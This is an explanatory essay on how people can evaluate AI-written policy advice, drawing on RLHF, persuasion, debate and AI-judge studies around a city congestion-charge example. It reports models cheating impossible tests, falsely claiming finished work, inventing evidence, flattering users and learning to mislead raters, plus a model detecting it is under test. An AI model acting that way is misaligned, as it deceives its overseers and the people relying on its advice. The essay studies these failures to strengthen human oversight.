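The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes the advice sounder if people reliably rate sound advice above unsound advice. If they can't tell the two apart, the training reinforces whatever else raises their ratings.

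### The errors that survive

Suppose 100 memos contain ten serious arithmetic mistakes and ten serious omissions of alternatives. Evaluators notice 80% of the arithmetic mistakes but only 10% of the omissions. If training removes each kind of error at the rate evaluators notice it, two arithmetic mistakes and nine omissions remain.

The memos now contain 11 errors instead of 20. The evaluators would have caught nine of the original errors, but they will catch only two or three of the remaining ones. The number of errors they report therefore falls by about 72%, while the actual number falls by 45%. A council that relied on their reports would think the system had improved much more than it had.

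Fabricated references are one example of an error that can get past evaluators. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), evaluators can tell real references from fake ones only by checking them, and the people who collect ratings tend to skip this expensive step.

Vague or misleading language can also increase as ratings improve. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

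*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. It also cites research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A mayor who has campaigned for a congestion charge should therefore be careful about mentioning the campaign when asking a model for a memo on the charge.

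### The best-rated of 16 drafts

Choosing among finished drafts has a similar effect, even without any training. Suppose a system writes 16 memos on the congestion charge and the city keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the sum of the memo's true quality, $Q$, and its surface appeal, $S$. The two are independent, both follow a normal curve, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the ratings is then

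$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41.$$

The highest of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning memo's rating is about $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.5$ points above average. Quality and appeal vary equally, so each accounts for half of this, or about 1.25 points.

The city has still done better than if it had picked a draft at random. But it has done worse than an evaluator who could see quality directly, and the rating makes the winner look twice as far above average as it is. The more appeal varies, the worse this gets:

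| Standard deviation of appeal | Rating of the winning draft | Its quality | Its appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

A second evaluator with the same tastes would also give the winning draft 2.5, so a second rating would not reveal the problem. An evaluator with different tastes would help more. If two evaluators respond to unrelated kinds of appeal and the city averages their ratings, the expected quality of the winner rises from 1.25 to 1.44.

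### Unfamiliar errors and shared errors

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research even without trying to deceive anyone. One reason they give is pressure for approval. They also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which reviewers miss because no person would make them. In their example, an AI system writes a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The other model can then tell from the file name that it is being tested.

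An AI system writing a policy memo might use bus timetables from a city of the same name in another country. An analyst who takes the bus to work wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, because they share training data and methods, and copies of one model share everything. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together. A city that asks one system for ten memos has the same problem. If the correlation between the errors in any two memos is 0.6, the ten memos are worth only as much as

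$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.6} \approx 1.6$$

independent ones, and a thousand would be worth only 1.7.

AI systems can also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but note that errors seem to get worse on harder tasks. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A system asked to forecast the state of a city centre in ten years will probably supply a forecast, even though that task may also be impossible.

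### How far the argument applies to strategy and policy

Bowkis and colleagues are writing about research on the safety of very advanced AI, where a single mistaken assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone noticed the error. Strategy and policy usually leave more room to correct mistakes. A city can try a congestion charge for a year, count the cars and abolish it if traffic doesn't fall, though it can't test the sale of its water company in the same way. Their argument is therefore stronger for decisions that are hard to reverse and for effects that nobody will measure.

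Approval shapes human advisers too, though less than it shapes AI systems. Consultants want another contract and civil servants want promotion, so they learn to write what their readers like. The difference between AI and human advisers may be smaller in politics than in research, since ministers have always been able to choose advisers who agree with them. But a fault in a popular AI system can appear in the memos of hundreds of councils in the same month, whereas consultants at different firms have different habits.

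The pressure to win raters' approval may be particularly strong for strategic advice. Developers can train a system to write code by running the code, but they can't test advice about a congestion charge that way. They have to rely on ratings from people, or from models that imitate people. A city that buys a system will seldom know how much of its training relied on such ratings.

Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training better judges would probably not be enough, and nor would structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. That seems right for the charge's effects in ten years' time, which people couldn't judge well however much training they had. But it's too pessimistic about the memo as a whole, because evaluators can be trained to find the $9 million error.

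### Wen and colleagues' experiment

To measure whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing, researchers need tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program. The researchers further trained small models from 2023 with RLHF.

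The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The reading task appears twice in the table because the researchers tried two reward models.

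| Task and reward model | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

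Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained version's arguments were more consistent, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

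The trained programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one example, a trained program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators could find its bug because its layout was clear. An evaluator who only redoes a few sums from the congestion memo could make the same mistake, because a memo can pass the checks people usually make and fail the others.

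### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind these results. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning which answers were right, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so because it wasn't given the passage. In repeat runs, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

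When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, the newer model learned little, but it did not repeat the original pattern of falling accuracy and rising reward. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

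They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests on people. They also found that the software had shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have made the code denser. Wen and colleagues told them they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. The original paper doesn't explain this and describes the training as standard.

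The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and the effect it found is probably larger than ordinary RLHF would produce. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They say that commercial systems have learned from users' reactions, rather than paid raters' judgements, to mislead people. A company that trains its advice system on clients' satisfaction scores is closer to using users' reactions than paid raters' judgements.

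The flawed version may also resemble strategic advice more than the corrected one. Neither the rater judging a memo's ten-year forecast nor the system that wrote it has a passage to check it against. When both have access to the truth, training on approval can improve accuracy, as it did in the replication. A city can bring its evaluators closer to that situation by giving them the traffic counts and time to read them.

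### Persuasion by AI systems and expert debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models against people who are good at arguing. An AI system or a person tried to persuade a participant of a position on British policy in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

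The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

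The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The researchers can't say why making more claims is more persuasive, but people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

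Persuading people doesn't necessarily mean misleading them, since an AI system that uses true facts and good arguments may leave them better informed. The participants were volunteers in an online survey, and nobody had asked them to find errors. A trained evaluator has the sources, a rubric and more than 14 minutes. They can also reread a memo, and they won't face new arguments when they object to it. The study therefore doesn't show how often an AI system could get a bad memo past such an evaluator, but it gives good reason to doubt that evaluators will notice false claims just by reading attentively.

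When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. But a council that votes a week after reading a memo makes its decision long before that much time has passed.

### Trendslop

AI systems can also give bad advice without making any false claims, by recommending the same popular option to everyone. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between two options in each of seven common business dilemmas, such as whether to compete by making a distinctive product or by selling a standard one more cheaply. Each model answered each question 50 times.

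Almost all the models strongly preferred distinctive products over low prices, using technology to help workers over using it to replace them, and the long term over the short term. They differed substantially only on whether a company should look for new markets or get more out of its existing business. The researchers call this preference for fashionable ideas "trendslop".

They then ran more than 15,000 trials with GPT-5 with the question reworded. For the preferences for distinctive products and for helping workers, no rewording reduced the share of fashionable answers by even 2%. The other five preferences shifted more, but mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order made the fashionable answer 19% less likely, but this doesn't indicate better reasoning.

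In another 15,000 trials, the researchers varied how much detail they gave about the company, which might be a bank, a technology startup or a non-profit. This changed the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average, sometimes making them more common. A memo can therefore discuss a company's circumstances at length even when they had little effect on its recommendation.

Romasanta and colleagues blame the models' training text, in which writers praise innovation far more often than efficient supply chains. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) also traces both the strengths and the weaknesses of LLMs to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. But the wording of the options may explain part of the result. Few people would choose "commoditization" over "differentiation" if they knew nothing else about the options, and a model might answer differently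 if asked about being the cheapest supplier. People also follow fashions, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the problem with AI advice may predate AI.

When GPT-5 didn't have to choose between two strategies, it often recommended doing both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. They advise readers to treat any mixed strategy as a warning sign. That advice is too strict for public policy, where a city can sensibly introduce a charge, raise parking fees and buy buses. A mixed recommendation is suspicious when it leaves out what the city would have to give up.

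### Faults that show only across many cases

The trendslop study's evidence is that the system gave the same advice to different companies. Nobody knew the right answer for each company, so the study doesn't show that any particular recommendation was wrong. Developing a distinctive product may be good advice for a startup, and a reader could find the reasons convincing. The reader would have to see the bank and the construction firm get the same advice to suspect that the system wasn't responding to the differences between them.

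Suppose an AI system advises 40 cities and recommends a congestion charge to 38 of them. If a charge is right for only 20, at least 18 cities got bad advice. Each council sees only its own memo, which looks reasonable, and even a perfect record of all 40 recommendations wouldn't show which ones were wrong. If a system recommends an option in a share $a$ of cases and the option is right in a share $b$, at least $|a-b|$ of its recommendations are wrong. Nobody knows $b$ for congestion charges, but a city could test the system on 20 briefs written so that a charge is plainly unsuitable in half of them.

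Choi, in *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, built six scenarios from the history of the carmaker Tesla and found that models chose technological leadership too often. Their choices also changed when the scenario named the company. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave models dilemmas with equally legitimate options, each favoured by different cultures. The models tended to choose the options typical of Nordic and Germanic countries, and gave very similar reasons each time. All the prompts were in English, which may have influenced the result.

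### Signs and countermeasures

Most of these failures leave some sign that an evaluator can look for:

| Failure | Sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Good writing passes for good analysis | Evaluators praise the clarity and cite no particular claim | Score the analysis before reading the conclusion |
| Invented or selective evidence | Exact figures that all support the recommendation | Open the source and read what the memo left out |
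| Too many claims to check | Evaluators run out of time | Limit the length, then check the claims the advice depends on and a random few of the others |
| A fashionable default | Reasons that would suit any city | Change the facts and see whether the advice changes |
| A blend of every option | No mention of what the city would give up | Ask for the strongest rejected option |
| AI systems share an error | Several memos agree for the same reasons | Count them as little more than one opinion, and ask someone who hasn't read them |
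| An error no person would make | Often none | Check basics that seem too obvious to check, such as whether the data are for the right city |

Evaluators who already know a memo's conclusion may judge each argument by whether it supports that conclusion. To avoid this, the organiser removes the summary and the recommendation from the memo. Evaluators read the evidence and the options, score the analysis, and write down what they would recommend before they see the memo's recommendation. If most of them would have recommended parking fees from the same evidence, the memo needs to include a reason for choosing the charge instead. The method works less well when the whole text argues for one option, because evaluators can guess the recommendation.

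Changing the facts requires access to the system, because someone has to run it again with an altered brief. Some changes should affect the advice, and others shouldn't:

| Change to the brief | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| State law forbids charges on city roads | Yes |
| 4,000 vehicles enter each day instead of 40,000 | Probably |
| Most low-paid drivers have no bus | At least the start date or the exemptions should |
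| Parking fees come before the charge in the list of options | No |
| The city has a different name | No |

A system may give different answers to the same brief, so one run of each version isn't enough. If it recommends a charge in 90% of runs with the original brief, the city needs about 17 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% with the new one. Someone should read the recommendations instead of searching the memos for the new fact, because the system may mention that there are no buses and recommend the charge anyway. Even if the advice changes when it should, its advice for the original city may still be wrong.

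A less demanding check is to ask the system for the strongest case for an option it rejected. The city asks for a memo in favor of higher parking fees, using the same evidence and the same number of pages as the original. Romasanta and colleagues recommend something similar for business strategy, but they don't report testing whether it leads to better decisions. The evaluator then looks in the new memo for facts that the original should have included. The original comparison was incomplete if, for example, it left out that the city can raise parking fees within three months and without a new law.

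An AI system can write a fluent case for almost anything, so how persuasive the new memo sounds is not useful evidence. Evaluators should also ask for the memo before they settle on a score, since people who have already decided may read it only to find reasons to reject it.

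## Using AI critics, debate and AI judges to help evaluators

Asking a system to argue for an option it rejected is a simple way to use AI to check AI-written advice. The field of scalable oversight studies more systematic methods, which are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A city with the $6 memo could have a model criticise it, have two models argue for and against the charge in front of an evaluator, or have a model score the memo in the evaluator's place.

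### Why AI help might work

An AI critic can help because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. An evaluator may read a memo four times without noticing that its revenue forecast includes 6,000 drivers a day who will have stopped coming. If a critic points to the sentence and explains the problem, the evaluator can redo the multiplication in a minute. The critic can be useful even if a dozen of its other objections are wrong, as long as each is specific enough to check, unlike "The forecast underestimates political resistance."

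In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each side gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the evaluator doesn't have to find them alone. If one side says that a neighbouring city's congestion charge cut traffic by 15%, the other can reply that fuel prices jumped in the same month. Debate works only if the person judging finds true arguments more persuasive, on average, than false ones. It also fails when both copies make the same mistake, because neither will point it out.

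An AI judge can read every source, apply one rubric to hundreds of memos and average out its random errors by scoring each memo fifty times at little cost. It may also know more than the evaluator about a memo's subject, such as traffic. It doesn't improve the evaluator's own judgment, however, and it has to be right where the AI that wrote the memo was wrong. The two may have learned from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

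### People who could question the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether help of this kind makes people more accurate than simply believing the model would. In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects that few of them were likely to know. The researchers told them that the model, GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. Each participant got three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had answered wrongly.

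Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned the model in a chat window for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer, which made the exercise a short debate.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
| After the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| After the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
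| All participants after the chat | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The chat helped participants a lot, but they would have done even better by copying the model every time. Neither the two arguments nor telling half the participants about a bonus for good questioning produced a significant overall gain.

The model was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and participants got 72 of them right, or 37.5%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Compared with copying the model's answers, they gained about 9 percentage points by overruling wrong answers and lost about 13 by overruling right ones.

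Suppose a model is right in a share $r$ of cases, and an evaluator is right in a share $a$ of those cases and a share $b$ of the others. The evaluator's accuracy is $ra + (1-r)b$, which is higher than the model's only if

$$\frac{b}{1-a} > \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The better a model is, the harder it is for people to add anything by checking its answers. In Study 1, evaluators were about 2.1 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a sound one, but they needed to be more than 3 times as likely to improve on the model. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19, so an evaluator who wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers would have to catch more than 95% of the wrong ones.

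The formula treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ratio needed in Study 1 falls from 3 to 1.5, which the participants exceed. A city is often in this position, since adopting an unlawful charge may set it back years, compared with perhaps a week for sending back a good memo.

Participants in the study who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more often right when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. However, these participants' probabilities were less accurate overall (a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others, where lower is better).

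Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants had overcome a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies or had pieced the answer together from several of them, so participants' own scrutiny succeeded in about a fifth of the 192 cases. It may succeed less often with newer systems, since wrong answers that are consistent with each other leave no contradictions to find.

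### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In Study 2, participants had more time and could use outside sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain at least $840 each to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

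Participants with the list of questions got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the first wave, participants with the list were slightly less accurate (72% against 74%). This disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The lists may not have been very good, because experts judged that only about 40% of the questions on them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

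At 20 minutes a question, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research and ended up no more accurate than if they had believed GPT-4 from the start. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any of the claims that led to a conclusion made participants surer of the conclusion itself. An evaluator who confirms the memo's 40,000 vehicles, $6 charge and 250 days could become surer of the $60 million in the same way.

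Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two got 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Among the 106, scores varied by about as much as luck alone would produce on 48 questions. Seeing GPT-4's answers may therefore have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores, though ten people are too few to be sure.

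Both studies used models from 2023, questions with two options, and people without specialist training. An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results. People who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. The successful participants may just have answered the questions they knew and believed the model on the rest.

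That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't. This advantage will probably shrink in medicine and law. It may last longer in a city hall, where an official might know things nobody has written down, such as that the main bridge closes next year or that the bus company has trouble hiring drivers.

### Evidence for debate

The main results in favour of debate come from experiments that compared it with a weak alternative. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate after hearing two sides than after hearing one adviser. But as Recchia and colleagues explain, the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. The experimenters could arrange this only because they knew the answer to every question.

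An adviser that chooses which side to argue is harder for debate to outperform, because it is usually right. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker AI models as judges, found that debate had no consistent overall advantage over such an adviser. Debate made the judges more accurate when the adviser was wrong and less accurate when it was right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model of the time in which a scalable oversight method had outperformed this kind of adviser.

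None of this shows how well debate would help evaluators judge whether a city should charge drivers. There may be no right answer for the honest side to defend, and a side may win just because it shares the evaluator's values. A debate can still bring out facts. Since AI systems can persuade people by piling up claims, the city could give both sides the same short word limit. It could also ask the evaluator to list the claims that went unanswered instead of naming a winner, and run the debate again with the sides exchanged. If the same model comes out ahead both times, the evaluator has learned which model argues better, but very little about whether the city should adopt the charge.

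AI critics need testing too. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems the models could solve themselves. If a critic finds no serious faults in a memo, that is weak evidence that there are none.

### AI judges on business models, tax and policy

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, asked AI models to predict which business models would succeed. They ran two studies with 60 business models each. The first used business models written by AI, and the second used ones that people had entered in a competition. An AI judge read two business models from the same industry and chose the more promising one. The researchers repeated this with AI models from five developers and with several prompts,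 and told the judges to answer as a founder, an investor or an industry expert.

An AI judge's single verdict often depended on which business model came first. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's research summary, *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, GPT-4 Turbo reasoning step by step made the same choice in both orders for 80.9% of pairs. This was the most consistent combination of judge and prompt in the first study. In the second study, GPT-3.5 made the same choice in both orders for only 29.9% of pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 must often have chosen by position.

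Pooling verdicts removes much of this error. When every pair appears in both orders, a preference for whichever comes first adds equally to every business model's total. The pooled rankings correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts in both studies. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, was 0.46 in the first study, similar to human non-experts', and 0.72 in the second. Adding more verdicts improved agreement more than adding different kinds of judge.

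The pooled ranking was worse at identifying the experts' favourite. It picked the same business model as the experts in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second, while non-experts did so in two of ten. With an average of six business models per industry, random picks would match in one or two of the ten. A pooled ranking could therefore help an investor shorten a long list, but it would often miss the experts' favourite. The experts' rankings were also predictions, so neither study shows whose favourites would have made money.

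AI judges did worse on tax strategies. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave two models the facts, goals and legal texts behind 36 known schemes for reducing American taxes, and had each model devise its own scheme for every case. A tax expert graded the 72 results from 0 (could not work even with substantial changes) to 3 (works legally and commercially). AI judges then graded some of the results with the same rubric. The Spearman correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for both Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and 0.30 for Claude 4.

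Claude 4 never gave a 0, and it graded half of the schemes higher than the expert did. In a separate test, the researchers broke each of the 36 known schemes by replacing one step. An expert would have called none of the broken schemes viable, but o3 called 12 viable, Gemini 2.5 called 14 and Claude 4 called 20. The researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until none of the three models called any of the schemes "correct", so the absence of that grade is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

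Agreement was much higher on PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test AI models. Most of the questions have fixed answers. For the open-ended ones, two AI judges compare each answer with a reference answer and score it from 0 to 5 for the key points it contains. The judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with those of PhD candidates in public policy who used the same rubric, and differed from them by 0.42 points on average. Bao and colleagues do not report how many answers this comparison included.

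### Why the results differ

The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because some use scores and others use ranks. But the judges were also doing very different jobs:

| What the AI judge assessed | What it had to go on | Human comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which business model will succeed | Its own opinion, pooled over many runs | Business experts | 0.67 |
| A whole tax scheme | A rubric | A tax expert | 0.30 to 0.48 |
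| One missing step in a tax scheme | A rubric and the real step | A tax expert | 0.89 |
| An open-ended policy answer | A rubric and a reference answer | PhD candidates in public policy | 0.87 |

The third row comes from another of Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests, in which models had to fill in a step removed from a known scheme. The AI judge only had to decide how closely the model's answer matched the real step. The researchers say the correlation was higher because a single step is easier to grade than a whole scheme. Another likely reason is that the judge had the real step. In both rows with correlations near 0.9, the judge was comparing two texts and didn't have to know whether a strategy would work.

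The questions also differed in how hard the answers were to judge. One PolicyBench example asks which part of Washington's housing strategy conflicts with a politician's aim of reducing reliance on government aid, and the answer is the funding for emergency rental assistance. A reader can recognise that answer in a few seconds, whereas judging a new tax scheme can take hours of legal research, and one overlooked clause can lower its score from 3 to 0.

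The tax expert was grading whether a scheme would work, while the PhD candidates were grading whether an answer contained the listed points. Most people who know the field could probably agree on whether a point is there. So the 0.87 is good evidence that an AI judge can apply a list of points, but it hardly shows that the judge can tell whether a policy is wise.

Scoring against a reference can also penalise good ideas. One of the schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview worked and appears to be new, since the researchers found no record of it in court decisions or tax documents. The expert gave it a 3. A judge that compared it with the known scheme for the same case would probably have given it a low score. Likewise, if the reference for the congestion memo assumes a charge, the judge will mark down a memo that proposes something better.

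Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) separate these two qualities in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*. They had models write recommendations from reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. Five specialists rated each recommendation in a sample of 240 on how well it fitted the evidence and, separately, on how closely it matched the human-written recommendation. The AI judges rated only the match. The researchers report that their evaluation methods gave conflicting results, so a city should not assume that a good match means good advice.

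### Judges that don't know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested directly how much a reference answer helps. They collected 1,200 AI answers to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and had three analysts mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The AI judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate those a judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the analysts when GPT-4o had to choose the correct answer from a pair:

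| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, agreement across all questions rose from 0.47 to 0.64, but the whole gain came from questions it could already answer. On questions it couldn't answer, agreement was close to chance. With a correct reference, it judged those questions almost as well as the rest.

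GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct worked about as well as human-written references, so references don't have to come from people as long as they are correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

A good reference can sometimes make up for a weaker judge. When judges graded one answer at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

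These figures probably overstate somewhat how useful the references are. The analysts also had the human-written answers, so they and the AI judges were partly relying on the same material. The researchers also excluded the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, and most of a strategic memo would fall into that group.

No one can write a correct reference answer for whether the city should adopt the charge. Experts could agree on a model answer, but the AI judge would then grade memos by how closely they match it, including any mistakes in it. Having the judge write its own ideal memo first and grade against that would be worse, because it recreates the condition in which GPT-4o scored 0.14. The city also can't identify which questions the judge is unable to answer, because it would need to know the correct answers to do so.

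The city can still write reference answers for parts of the memo. For example, the correct revenue is $51 million if traffic falls by 15%, and the city's lawyer can state whether the law allows a charge. Staff can also list what any memo on the subject should cover, including options such as parking fees and groups such as night-shift nurses. An AI judge can check hundreds of memos against such a list, as Forum AI's judges check answers against its written standards. The judge's scores for anything else in a memo are untested opinions.

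### Preference for their own outputs

Krumdick and colleagues found that AI judges were more likely to pass wrong answers they had written themselves, whatever kind of reference answer they were given. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and human-written references made it smaller.

A preference for a familiar style or a lack of knowledge could explain this. A model that gets a question wrong when answering will tend to get it wrong again when grading, and so approve its own mistake. Removing the author's name from the memo wouldn't help in either case.

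PolicyBench may have this problem. Its four judge models are also among the 11 models that Bao and colleagues tested, so a model could end up grading its own answers. Their test of "self-scoring bias" measures how well models do on questions they wrote, not how they grade their own answers. GPT-4o scored 7 percentage points higher on its own questions than on the standard set, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15 points lower.

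The city should therefore take its judge from a different developer than the system that wrote the memo. This reduces the problem without removing it, because different developers' models learn from overlapping text. To measure what remains, the city could plant the same flaws in memos by two systems, A and B, and have each system judge all of them. Suppose these are the shares of flawed memos that pass:

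| | Memos by A | Memos by B |
|---|---|---|
| A judges | 60% | 40% |
| B judges | 50% | 45% |

System A passes its own flawed memos 20 percentage points more often than system B's. But B also passes A's memos 5 points more often than its own, so part of A's 20-point gap may be due to A's memos being more convincing. Subtracting B's gap from A's gives 15 points, which is the sum of the two systems' preferences for their own memos.

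### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving AI the searching and matching, and giving people the decisions about what the findings mean. For the congestion memo, the work could go in this order:

1. The evaluator reads the evidence and options without the recommendation, then writes down a preliminary score and what they would recommend.
2. A critic from another developer lists up to ten objections. Each has to point to a sentence in the memo or name something missing from it.
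3. The evaluator checks the objections that would change the recommendation, and looks just as hard for evidence against the claims that the critic accepted.
4. An AI judge scores the memo on the criteria for which the city has written references, such as the arithmetic and the list of alternatives.
5. The evaluator gives a final score and records what changed it. The council decides how much the charge's effects on different people should count.

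The evaluator gives a preliminary score before seeing the AI's input because people in Study 2 who saw the AI's answer before doing their research became more confident in that answer. A preliminary score won't prevent this, since those participants had also recorded a first estimate, but it shows how much the AI changed the evaluator's judgment.

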